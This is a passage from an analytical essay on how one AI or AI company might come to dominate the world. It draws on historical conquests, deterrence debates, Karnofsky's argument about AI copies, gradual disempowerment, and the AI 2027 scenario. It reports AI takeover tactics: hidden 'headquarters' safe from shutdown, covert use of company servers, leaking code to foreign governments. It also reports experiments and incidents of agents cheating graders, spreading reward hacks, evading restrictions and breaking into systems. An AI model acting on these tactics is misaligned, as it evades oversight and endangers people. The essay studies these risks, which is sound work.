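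A government can avoid this problem, because it can tax the boom and spend the proceeds on a secret project. Christiano readily agreed that a major power could pull ahead of the others in technology and "eventually be able to win a war handily" (quoted in Kokotajlo's review), and that this would happen sooner if progress sped up, but he didn't think a company could do the same.

Kokotajlo replied that he was imagining a company taking over the American government from inside, not going to war with the United States. The company would do this through lobbying and activism with the help of advanced technology, "and maybe some skullduggery". He usually also imagined that the company's own AIs had taken over the company first. He thought small groups had often gained control of large ones in history.

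If he is right, an AI could skip most of the relative doublings that other growth stories require. An AI with a millionth of the world's resources that gained control of the American state would immediately control an economy that produces about a quarter of world output. It would still have to deal with the other three quarters, but from a much stronger position.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

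In a 2020 essay, Kokotajlo described three cases from the early sixteenth century in which a few hundred or a few thousand Europeans overcame much larger powers. He was not a historian, but he later read several books on the subject and felt they supported the essay.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, and its capital, Tenochtitlan, had more than 200,000. Cortés entered the city as a guest, took the emperor hostage and tried to rule through him. When the Spanish governor of Cuba sent a force twice as large to arrest him, he defeated it and recruited the survivors. In 1520 the Aztecs drove him out of the capital with heavy losses.

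Cortés returned to Tenochtitlan in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, so almost all of the city's conquerors were native Mexicans. Many came from Tlaxcala, a state long hostile to the Aztecs. The Tlaxcalans could reasonably have thought they were using a band of foreigners to destroy their enemy, and for a time they would have been right.

The Spaniards' technology helped them, but less than one might expect. They had steel, horses and guns, but the guns were slow to reload, and many soldiers swapped their metal armour for Aztec quilted cotton, which was more comfortable and nearly as good. Kokotajlo doubted that 500 local warriors with all of Cortés's equipment, and training to use it, could have conquered Mexico.

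Disease is the most common alternative explanation. Smallpox reached Mexico with the force sent to arrest Cortés, after he had taken the emperor hostage. It killed his allies as well as his enemies, and he still had to fight his way into a city with a very large army. Kokotajlo concluded that disease wasn't the main cause. But an epidemic can also break up alliances and kill leaders, and the Aztecs lost a new emperor to smallpox in the middle of the war.

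Disease clearly mattered more in Peru. When Francisco Pizarro arrived in 1532 with 168 soldiers, the Inca empire was suffering from an epidemic and finishing a civil war between two brothers. Pizarro invited the winner, Atahualpa, to a meeting, ambushed his attendants and captured him. Pizarro gave orders through Atahualpa for months, then killed him, allied with some of the Inca generals and took the capital, Cuzco. His puppet emperor, Manco Inca, later rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but couldn't retake the city. Spain didn't complete the conquest until 1572.

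The third case, Afonso de Albuquerque, involved neither an epidemic nor a civil war. From 1506 he set out to seize the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers. His enemies were often richer and sometimes had more cannons, though the Portuguese had better ships. He also made use of local quarrels. For example, a Hindu corsair named Timoji urged him to attack Goa and brought ships and men of his own. Albuquerque took ports, which are much easier to hold than empires. Kokotajlo says he had carried out his plan by 1513, but Albuquerque failed to take Aden that year, so the Red Sea route stayed open to his rivals.

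Kokotajlo thought the missing factor was skill in strategy and diplomacy, which came from experience. The Portuguese had spent a century seizing ports and building forts along the African coast, and Pizarro could copy Cortés. The Incas had never met anyone like the Spanish and didn't expect a guest to kidnap their emperor.

In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk from the same year, Kokotajlo described conquest as a diplomatic process of persuading people to obey you. A conqueror can begin with a small group because each victory brings new allies for the next battle, and these can include defeated enemies. The coalition can grow very fast because its members already exist, so an AI that persuaded an army to follow it would not have to build one.

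This explains how power changes hands better than a comparison of total resources does, but it has a weakness when applied to AI. Cortés knew more about meeting strangers than the Aztecs did, whereas modern governments have long experience of spies, coups and foreign influence, and no AI has taken over a country. Kokotajlo expected greater intelligence to make up for lack of experience. It may, but his historical cases can't show this, since he didn't think the conquistadors were much cleverer than their enemies.

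### The East India Company

The closest historical match to Kokotajlo's scheming corporation is the East India Company, a trading firm founded in London in 1600. A century later, its head office still had only 35 permanent employees, according to Open Magazine's *The First Predator*. Yet between 1756 and 1803 the company replaced the Mughal Empire as the ruler of most of India, as the historian William Dalrymple recounts in a book reviewed by the Lowy Institute.

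The Mughal Empire was already breaking up into rival states, and the National Army Museum attributes part of the fighting in India to the Company's interventions in their quarrels. The decisive intervention was in Bengal, one of the richest of these states. At Plassey in 1757, Robert Clive led about 3,100 men, 2,100 of them Indian soldiers, against some 50,000 under Bengal's ruler, Siraj ud-Daulah. Clive had made a deal with Mir Jafar, one of the ruler's commanders, and powerful Bengali bankers supported the plot. Mir Jafar kept his large part of the army out of the fighting. The Company won with fewer than 30 of its men killed, and it made Mir Jafar the new ruler.

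In 1764, at Buxar, about 7,000 Company troops beat some 40,000 under three allied Indian rulers, this time in a real battle. The Mughal emperor then granted the Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes. This let the Company compound its power, because the taxes paid for Indian soldiers, who took more territory, which brought in more taxes. Its forces eventually grew to over 250,000 men, according to World History Encyclopedia's *The Armies of the East India Company*.

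Technology played a small part in the East India Company's conquest of India. At Plassey the Company's men covered their gunpowder when it rained and their opponents didn't, but the Bengali side had more and heavier guns. Indian states could buy European weapons and hire European officers, and the rockets of Mysore, in southern India, were good enough for the British to copy. The Company's strengths were drill, regular pay and access to credit. Disease killed large numbers of the soldiers it sent from Europe.

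These cases support Kokotajlo's claim that a small group can gain control of a much larger one. They give less support to his example of a company that captures the American government, because the conquerors all took over distant states, not their own, while an AI company would have to capture the state that polices it. Spain sent a viceroy to govern Mexico in 1535, and Cortés died out of power. Spanish rivals murdered Pizarro in 1541. The Portuguese king replaced Albuquerque in 1515. The East India Company had many friends in Parliament, but Parliament began to regulate it in 1773, and the British government took over its territories in 1858.

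Revolutions are better precedents for that. The Bolshevik party had about 24,000 members at the start of 1917 and held Russia's main cities by the end of the year. Three years of war had destroyed the authority of the government and the discipline of the army. Like Pizarro and Clive, the Bolsheviks took over a state that was already collapsing.

### The expeditions that failed

Anyone who picks famous conquests as examples will tend to find that small forces win. Kokotajlo considered this objection in his essay. He pointed out that Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque all came from the same part of Europe within a few decades, which would be an odd coincidence if they had merely been lucky. Also, when he began writing, he knew only about Cortés and Pizarro. He predicted a similar case from about the same time, went looking and found Albuquerque.

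That prediction is evidence of a real pattern, but it doesn't tell us how often such attempts succeed, because Kokotajlo was looking for a success. An audience member at his talk asked about conquistadors who had failed. He guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved, and said that Cortés and Pizarro had nearly ended the same way.

Some failures are as striking as the successes. Pánfilo de Narváez, who commanded the force sent to arrest Cortés, landed in Florida in 1528 and marched inland with about 300 men, of whom four reached Mexico alive. In 1539 Hernando de Soto, who had been with Pizarro in Peru, began leading more than 600 men through what is now the southeastern United States. He met many well-organised peoples, conquered none of them and died during the expedition.

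In 1578 King Sebastian of Portugal invaded Morocco with a much larger army than Albuquerque ever had. He also had a local ally, a deposed sultan who was fighting his uncle for the throne. The Moroccans destroyed Sebastian's army and killed him, and two years later the king of Spain took over Portugal. The East India Company went to war with the Mughal Empire in 1686, when the empire was still strong and mostly united. The company lost and had to ask for a pardon and pay a fine.

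A low success rate would not be very reassuring if many AIs were able to try. But each failure would warn people, and the conquistadors' victims had no such warning. The Company's two wars also suggest that an attempt is most likely to work when the target has already weakened. The Company's military methods improved between 1686 and 1757, but the empire it was fighting changed more.

Kokotajlo argued that conquest makes further conquest easier, and a listener asked why, in that case, nobody has conquered the world. Kokotajlo answered that nobody has all the money either, although having money makes it easier to get more. Empires become harder to hold as they grow, because messages take longer to arrive, more languages are involved, and people feel less need to stick together when the enemy is weak and far away. Another listener estimated that large premodern empires rarely grew much beyond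 60 million people. The Mongol empire reached about 110 million, then split within a generation.

An AI might escape some of these limits. Its copies could exchange messages in a fraction of a second, and if they kept the same aims they would have no reason to fight over the succession. But the conquerors also faced rivals of similar strength. The Company had to defeat the French before it could dominate India, and the Dutch later took much of Portugal's trade in Asia. Kokotajlo himself noted that for most of the past two centuries, several great powers could each have seized far more of the world if the others hadn't been there to resist.

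### What rivals could do

The second, third and fourth projects could join forces against the first. Kokotajlo expected this to be hard, because he thought AI research depended on a few gifted people talking face to face, which is difficult to arrange between competitors. A coalition would also have to keep its discoveries secret so that the leader couldn't use them, and large groups are bad at keeping secrets.

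If it succeeded, though, the effect could be severe. A leader that gets 90% of its new ideas from public work would lose most of its progress if everyone else stopped publishing. The coalition might not even have to share its research, since it could refuse to sell the leader chips. But a coalition strong enough to do this could become dominant itself, as Kokotajlo pointed out, and then it would matter who controlled its AI.

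States have harsher options. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state that tries to get superintelligence first would provoke its rivals to stop it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's AI chief. They also write that a country with the only superintelligence might be as overwhelming as the Spanish conquistadors were to the Aztecs. A rival that believed this would have a strong reason to act early.

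They call the resulting standoff *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Rivals would first spy on the leading project. If they saw it heading for a monopoly, they could sabotage it secretly, for instance by damaging a training run, then escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to missile strikes on data centres or power stations. If every state knows that its rivals can do this, none should expect to gain from racing to build superintelligence.

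The scheme depends on rivals being able to see what is happening and stop it in time. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum object in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that AI could make projects much better at detecting intruders. If covert sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, rivals could only threaten missile strikes, a situation they consider dangerously unstable. A state whose only options are to do nothing or bomb a nuclear power may well do nothing until it is too late.

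*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which the two wrote with Matthew Rendall, weighs the chance of a preventive war. States have gone to war because they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. But leaders who have never seen superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction. Because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, it is hard to imagine either attacking the other over activity that looks harmless. They might still take the risk if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way, much as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. A race could also make war more likely over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

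Two governments could also look at the same project and disagree about who was ahead, because nobody can count an AI's abilities the way they count planes and missiles. The leading side might think it had a decisive advantage when it didn't, or a rival might attack a project that posed no threat. Espionage could prevent such mistakes by keeping leads small. If each side can steal the other's best models within months, neither needs to bomb the other's projects, although the thieves also get any dangerous abilities the models have.

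Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to critics that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They argue that states will want to sabotage such a rival whether or not anyone likes the theory, and that governments can only try to make the situation more stable. They are probably right that other states would want to respond, but whether those states could act in time depends on the size of the lead. A threat that works against a project three years from dominance might be useless against one three weeks away.

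The leading company's own government would have easier options. It could tax the company, regulate it or take it over, as Britain eventually did with the East India Company. It could also turn off a data centre on its own territory without using missiles. These options fail if the company, or its AI, has already won over the officials who would have to give the order.

Deterrence is also less useful against an AI that recruits allies, as Cortés did in Tlaxcala. *Triple Risk* cites the researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that an escaped AI could send its code to foreign governments that have little to lose, and promise to help them dominate the world. Each government would have a reason to accept, if only because another might. Kokotajlo imagined a war between people with AI advisers and people without them, in which the first group wins and its advisers turn out to be in charge. Governments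 can threaten to bomb an enemy's data centre, but they would find it much harder to act against an AI that was already advising them.

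## Millions of copies of one model working throughout society

A government that takes advice from an AI probably buys the service from a company that sells the same model to thousands of other customers. These customers install the AI themselves and pay for the computers it runs on, so it doesn't have to win over one institution after another, as Cortés did. One model could do a large part of the world's thinking. This would be dominance by one AI only if the copies acted together, which is far from certain.

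### Strength in numbers

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, argues that AIs no cleverer than people could still overpower humanity if there were enough of them and they coordinated. Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, imagined AIs that can do roughly what a person working remotely can do.

There could be a lot of them because training a model takes far more computing than running it. Karnofsky took his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, choosing ones that fit human-level AI arriving around 2036. Training takes 10^30 arithmetic operations, and one copy then needs 10^14 operations a second to run. A company that has just finished training still has the computers. If it spends the same amount of computing again on running copies, it gets

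10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds,

or about 317 million years of work. It could therefore run some 300 million copies for a year, which is more than a thousand times the staff of Google and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and look for ways to fit more copies on each one, so Karnofsky thought that their number might soon reach billions.

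People could still switch off the data centres, so in Karnofsky's account the AIs would behave well for most of this time, while their numbers grew and companies put them in charge of more vehicles, robots and weapons. They would also look for a "headquarters", meaning servers and factories safe from shutdown. They might pay or threaten people to rent property for them, or secretly use a company's servers while making it look as if the servers were doing the company's work. Once they had a headquarters, AIs elsewhere could start cooperating with it. People who shut those AIs down would lose the use of their own machines just when they needed them.

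Karnofsky thought that keeping the number of AIs small might not help. If human-level AI existed but ran on only a tiny part of the world's computers, an AI that escaped would find plenty of spare machines and few competitors for them. He described this situation as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", a phrase he borrowed from the researcher Carl Shulman.

The headquarters is the weakest step in Karnofsky's argument, because a data centre big enough for millions of copies uses as much power as a city, and its suppliers and electricity company know where it is. He had better grounds for saying that a population of AIs this large would be a serious opponent if it united, though he openly assumed, rather than argued, that it would.

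### What has changed since 2022

Models have improved much faster than Karnofsky's dates suggest, with much less computing. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, the largest training run it knew of in 2025. Companies have since used more, but still far less than 10^30. Running a model has also turned out to take less computing than he assumed. A model that uses 100 billion of its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) for each fragment of a word needs about 200 billion operations per fragment. At 50 fragments a second, which is faster than anyone reads, that comes to 10^13 operations a second.

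| | Karnofsky's figures for about 2036 | Rough figures for a large model of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations to train | 10^30 | 5 × 10^26 |
| Operations per second to run one copy | 10^14 | 10^13 |
| Copies that the training computers could run for a year | 317 million | 1.6 million |
| Copies as a share of working-age people | 6% | 0.03% |

If a training run of that size had produced an AI as capable as a remote worker, its initial workforce would have been smaller than the American armed forces, including reserves. The actual number would be even lower, because chips generating text one token at a time sit idle for much of the time while data arrives from memory.

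Karnofsky also assumed that the training computers would be available after training. Developers now want those computers for the next model and serve customers from other data centres, so the number of copies depends mainly on how much work customers will pay for. In August 2025, probably about 200,000 copies of GPT-5 were running at once, well below what the chips allowed. A copy is also not yet a full substitute for a worker. The best agents of late 2026 still lose money running a shop, though they can finish many programming jobs that take a skilled person a day.

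The population could reach Karnofsky's number quickly, though. Tim Genewein, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, estimates that better chips, better algorithms and higher spending together multiply the world's effective AI computing about tenfold a year, according to Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026). At that rate, 1.6 million copies would become 300 million in two years and four months. After a decade, there would be about ten billion agents for every one today, which is more than the number of people alive.

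Genewein also calculates that efficiency gains alone might cut the cost of a workload from $1 billion today to $1,000 in ten years. That millionfold gain works out to about fourfold a year, so spending would have to rise two and a half times every year to make up the rest of the tenfold annual growth. The industry already spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and ten years of such increases would multiply that by about 10,000, to more than twenty times present world output. Spending growth will have to slow long before then unless AI makes the economy enormously bigger. But the millionfold gain in efficiency would be plenty for Karnofsky's argument without any increase in spending, if chip makers and programmers can keep up that rate of improvement for ten years.

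### Hall's community of AIs

J. Storrs Hall argued that a lone AI would do better to trade than to work on itself, but his paper *Engineering Utopia*, which Sotala discusses, describes a community of AIs that grows from 30,000 human equivalents to about 5 billion in a decade. The community would start out equal to a large company's workforce and end up equal to all the working-age people in the world. It would grow by a factor of about 167,000, doubling about every seven months. Genewein's computing estimate of tenfold growth a year is about twice as fast, with a doubling about every three and a half months.

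The community's internal trade grows faster than everyone else's. Sotala illustrates this with a mind that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person. If it hires another such mind for a job, the wait feels like an hour, but if it hires a person, the wait feels like six weeks. For mental work, fast AIs would therefore deal mostly with one another, and people would gradually drop out of the most productive part of the economy.

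Hall's community begins as many separate AIs that have their own jobs and compete for work. But Hall thought that such a community's behavior depends on the ideas that spread through it, and that a "cultural revolution" could sweep through a worldwide network of AIs within minutes. People couldn't supervise that as it happened. If Hall was right, millions of separate AIs might suddenly come to share an aim without any one of them having outgrown the rest.

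### Authority that people hand over

An AI could also gain power because people prefer its decisions to their own. A finance ministry might first have a model summarise reports, then ask it for options, then let it settle routine cases. Each step would save money and reduce mistakes. After some years, the officials who could have done the work would have retired without trained replacements. The minister could still overrule the model, but would be guessing. Meanwhile, the banks that the ministry regulates would have bought the same model and gone through the same steps.

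In this story, an AI can gain a great deal of control without owning anything. If one model has 40% of the market and its customers leave half of their decisions to it, it makes a fifth of all customers' decisions in that market. Its share of decisions can grow from a thousandth to a fifth in fewer than eight doublings, with customers paying for the growth.

Using many copies of one model could matter even if the model isn't plotting anything, because the copies would tend to make the same errors. Suppose 100 equally large banks ask 100 unrelated advisers how much to lend, and each adviser is typically wrong by 10% in one direction or the other. Most of the errors cancel, and total lending is off by about 1%. If all the banks ask copies of one model, the errors don't cancel, and total lending can be off by the full 10%. Similarly, a slight preference in one model, such as for policies that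 keep its supplier in business, could move a whole economy, while the same preference in one human official would make no difference.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and five colleagues, makes the general argument. It starts from the idea that economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well largely because they needed people. States needed taxpayers and soldiers, and firms needed workers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions lose their reason to look after human interests, and people lose the means to make them do so. Firms and states that keep humans in charge of everything would fall behind those that don't, so few could hold out. The effects also spread between areas, as when companies made rich by automation lobby for laws that speed it up.

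Kulveit and colleagues were worried about humanity losing control to a whole system of machines and institutions, which could happen without any single winner. This becomes a growth story for one AI only if one supplier gets a very large share of the market. The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho thinks a few might. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), he points out that a developer can sell a model anywhere over the internet, and that buyers use it as a general substitute for mental work. The leading companies could then control much of the world's cognitive labour and punish a country by cutting off its access, much like a general strike called from abroad. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely extreme. A supplier has little hold over a ministry that can replace it in a week, so the outcome depends, as he adds, on how hard it is for others to catch up with the leaders.

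People in the industry now discuss this sort of handover openly. Sam Altman of OpenAI told an audience at the Federal Reserve in July 2025 that society might come to rely on AI systems it can't understand and "veer off in a sort of strange direction", without any malice (The Washington Times, 2025). Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said in an October 2026 lecture at Harvard that the industry had quietly accepted that AI would take increasing control of governments and companies. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him explaining that people agreed on this because it seemed inevitable, not because they thought it was good.

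The writer Ruxandra Teslo moved to San Francisco in the autumn of 2026 and found that many people there regarded rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) cites the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose the direction for itself and for humanity. Teslo asks how anyone could satisfy themselves of that, and when the rest of humanity would get to consent.

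The disagreement became a public row in November. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The article quoted Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, as saying in February that "we really want to turn it over" in life-critical cases, though he had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI.

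Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He distinguished an AI governing society, which he opposes, from an AI carrying out a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also said his rivals were selling the same kind of automation while talking about human control.

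Amodei's distinction is clear in extreme cases but much less clear in the middle, where most delegation would happen. Deciding who gets a hospital bed or a loan is a task with a beginning and an end, and a government consists largely of such tasks. Amodei seems right that the companies differ less than their slogans do. Altman has called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", but OpenAI's customers decide how much authority to give its models, and each sees only its own small part of the total.

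### Are the copies one agent?

Copies of a model share the same weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, but they get different instructions and read different things once they are running. If their aims come mostly from the weights, a million copies may be a single AI in the strict sense. But copies that work for rival customers are opponents if instructions mostly determine their aims.

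The most useful experiment so far began as a study of collaboration. Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind published it in September 2026 as *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. They simulated a mathematics conference with 100 agents, which all ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and had the same basic instructions but different mathematical specialities, according to the technology site tbreak. The agents had to prove 71 statements in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. They could use a bulletin board, private messages and a library that stored every accepted proof. The researchers told them that cheating would earn no credit.

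In just under an hour, the agents solved 37 problems honestly. Then one of them found that it could make a statement trivially true by redefining its symbols, and the automatic grader accepted the result. The fake proofs went into the library like any others. Agents that opened them for ideas worked out the trick, and 27 minutes later the remaining 34 problems all counted as solved.

The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that nine agents cheated readily and five refused at first but then gave in, one of them after deciding that the threat of no credit was a bluff. The rules encouraged cheating, since each problem locked as soon as somebody submitted an accepted answer, and honest agents kept losing problems they were working on. Twenty-four agents protested. One tested the trick privately, declined to use it, posted a public warning and left.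 The other 62 never noticed. The researchers saw the same split when they ran the experiment again.

These copies weren't one agent in the sense that a takeover story requires. Of the 38 that knew about the cheat, almost two thirds opposed it. Much of the difference came from what each copy had read and how often it had lost out, so copies with identical weights behaved in opposite ways when their circumstances differed slightly. However, they disagreed only about a rule, and all 100 had the same overall task. The experiment gives little evidence about whether copies share deeper aims that would show up when more was at stake.

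A secret plan would be hard to keep among copies that react like this. If each copy that learns of a plan has a chance *p* of reporting it, and they decide independently, the chance that *n* copies all keep quiet is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is only 1% and 1,000 copies know of the plan, that chance is about one in 23,000. But copies may not decide independently. If the model tends to stay silent in a certain kind of situation, every copy in that situation may stay silent. Someone also has to read the reports. DeepMind's protesters sent theirs to a feedback address that no one was reading at the time. Clark (2026), in the newsletter *Import AI 472*, drew the hopeful conclusion that developers should give agents open channels to talk on and monitor them.

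In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran a larger set of experiments on how copies come to behave alike. The 20,111 agents were given programming problems that each included a faulty test, which they could pass only by writing code that the instructions forbade. When working alone, 7% of the agents cheated. When they could see that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the code of six neighbours, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

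This looks a lot like Hall's cultural revolution, and it happened to models whose weights never changed. It also means that testing a single copy can be a poor guide to what a group will do. But the change in behaviour didn't last. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. The figure fell to 39% when a fresh copy took over with only the first one's notes. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. One honest warning also greatly reduced cheating, unless the system had already accepted the cheat. Models also differed, with Claude Opus 5.5 reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, though Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than its OpenAI rival.

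Outside such experiments, copies have sometimes worked together with much less dissent. In June 2026, OpenAI agents that were only supposed to read the internet found a way to write to an obscure German wiki. They left about 18,000 posts there, sharing answers and ways around their restrictions, as Clark reports. Another group of OpenAI agents coordinated secretly and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Anderson concludes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents that are safe individually may not be safe as a group, and that misbehaviour picked up during a task may be correlated across copies.

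All of these agents worked for one company on the same or similar tasks, so each gained by helping the others. Copies that work for rival firms would gain less from helping one another, and they might not be very good at it. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team has found that agents use one another well as tools but struggle to deal with long-lived peers that have their own goals and no clear hierarchy. The evidence up to late 2026 is consistent with a population that can start acting together quickly and later stop. To take over through such a population, an AI would need its copies to hold the same aims for years, across different jobs and owners, and no experiment has yet tested anything like that.

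### Merging by agreement

AIs that start with different aims might decide to merge rather than fight. Suppose that A and B each want the world's resources for their own purposes. If they fight, A has a 60% chance of winning, and the war destroys 30% of the resources. A's expected share is then 42% of the current resources (0.6 × 0.7), and B's is 28% (0.4 × 0.7). Any peaceful division that gives A between 42% and 72% is better for both than war.

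People in this position sign a treaty and then watch each other for cheating. The cryptographer Wei Dai suggested in 2019 that AIs could do something more thorough. They could jointly build a successor that pursues a weighted mixture of their aims,

*U* = *w* *U*_A + (1 − *w*) *U*_B,

and hand everything over to it. Here *U*_A and *U*_B measure how well an outcome suits A and B, and *w* reflects A's bargaining strength. The form comes from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. If a group makes consistent choices under uncertainty, and is indifferent whenever all its members are, it must act as though it were maximising a weighted sum of their interests. The successor would be a single AI by any definition, although its aims would be a compromise.

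Mergers could be very fast. Ten AIs of equal size could become one in only four rounds of pairing up, and none would first have to outgrow the other nine. This makes rivalry between AIs a less reliable way to keep each of them in check.

A has to trust that the successor has the agreed aims and that B hasn't hidden a copy of itself. With present technology neither AI could know this, because nobody can determine a model's aims from its weights, and developers can't reliably train in exactly the aims they want. Two AIs could reduce the risk by transferring their resources a little at a time, which limits what either can lose to a single betrayal. But they would still need a successor they could both inspect. They would also need resources to transfer, and today AIs don't own the chips and bank accounts, whose owners would probably object. Mergers therefore seem more likely near the end of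 a growth story than at the start.

### Trade, property and law

Hanson expects AIs that develop within the economy to follow its rules. He thinks people should care more about whether future machines obey the law than about whether they share human values. He compares humans in a machine economy to retirees, who own a lot and produce little. Younger people don't kill retirees and take their houses, partly because that would endanger the property rights everyone else depends on. AIs would need contracts and courts to deal with one another, and the same laws would protect people. Humans might own a shrinking share of a fast-growing economy and still become very rich.

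Matthew Barnett, who co-founded the automation start-up Mechanize, adds that AIs with strange aims would usually do better to bargain than to fight. He has argued for letting AIs own property and make contracts. An AI that expects people to switch it off or retrain it has little to lose by rebelling, and savings and legal rights would give it more to lose.

An AI's incentive to keep the peace depends on how strong it is. Suppose a war would destroy 30% of all wealth and the winner would take the rest. An AI with 30% of the wealth and a 40% chance of winning expects 28% from a war, so it does slightly better by keeping the peace. If it later has 60% of the wealth and a 95% chance of winning, it expects 66.5% from a war and does better by fighting. Barnett could answer that an AI this successful would go on gaining lawfully, and that if it expected to reach 90% it would do better to wait. That's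 a fair point about violence, but the AI would still end up with nearly everything without breaking the law. Property law protects whoever owns the property, so it doesn't by itself stop one owner from getting most of it. Governments use taxes and competition law to limit such concentration, and Carvalho thinks competition policy would be a critical tool here.

Another reply to Hanson is that AIs could keep the law among themselves and stop applying it to people. European settlers in the Americas enforced one another's contracts and land titles while taking land from the people who already lived there. Taking from humans needn't make weaker AIs fear that they would be next, as Hanson might say it would, because the line between humans and machines is easy to agree on. Karnofsky makes a similar argument against the hope that many companies and governments with their own AIs would balance one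 another. He thinks that if the AIs have different goals from humans and are willing to cooperate with one another, the outcome depends on the strength of all the AIs against that of all the people.

Hanson's argument is strongest if there are many AIs that have conflicting interests and can't trust one another without courts. If the AIs merged, or turned out to be copies with the same aims, they would no longer need courts to deal with one another, and people would lose the protection those courts gave them.

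Delegation could weaken the law earlier and less dramatically. Courts, tax offices and police forces would also buy AI, because it would make them faster and cheaper. If they all bought the model that ran the largest companies, its copies would be inspecting the work of other copies. They might report what they found, as a quarter of DeepMind's agents did, or they might share blind spots, as the two agents in Project Vend did. A government could buy its inspection AI from a different supplier and pay people to read the reports. This would be less efficient, and officials would have to justify the extra cost each year that nothing went wrong.

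## A company whose AI does its AI research

The company that trained a model may have the most to gain from running hundreds of thousands of copies of it. The company could use them to design the next model, which would be better at designing models. Good's intelligence explosion works in the same way, but here it happens inside one of the world's richest companies, which starts with huge data centres, a large income and several rivals close behind.

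### The AI 2027 scenario

The best-known version is *AI 2027* (2025), a month-by-month story by Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues. Kokotajlo had by then left OpenAI and founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain concentrates on AIs that speed up AI research, to beat its American rivals and DeepCent, China's leading AI company.

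AI 2027 tracks the speed of OpenBrain's research with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 3 means the company's algorithms (its methods for building and running AIs) improve as much in one month as they would in three months if people did the research without AI.

| Date in the story | OpenBrain's best AI | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 |
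| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 |
| Mid-2027 | Improved Agent-3 | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 |

Agent-3 is mainly a brilliant programmer. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers at 30 times normal speed. That is like having 1.5 million programmers, but it raises the multiplier only from 3 to 4 because OpenBrain doesn't have enough chips to test all the code the copies write. Agent-4 is also better than any person at deciding what to test. Its 300,000 copies think about 50 times as fast as people, so they do roughly a year of thinking every week, and the human staff can no longer follow their work.

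OpenBrain's training has rewarded Agent-4 for getting results and appearing honest, and by this time it cares more about succeeding at research and gaining influence than about its makers' rules. When OpenBrain tells it to design its successor, it plans to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4. Researchers find signs of this, someone leaks their memo, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to stop. DeepCent stole Agent-2 in February and is now only about two months behind.

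The story then splits into two endings. In the one where an AI takes over, the committee votes six to four to carry on. Agent-5 makes itself extremely useful to the American government, which comes to rely on its advice and lets it help run the armed forces and a rapid build-up of robot factories. China does much the same with DeepCent's AI. The two AIs then negotiate a treaty to replace themselves with a successor they design together. The successor serves a compromise between the two AIs' aims, much like the mergers Wei Dai suggested, though the governments believe it will keep the peace. Once it has enough robots to do without people, it kills nearly everyone.

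### When research feeds on itself

OpenBrain's progress speeds up through a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AIs improve AI software while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. The explosion can therefore start without new chip factories.

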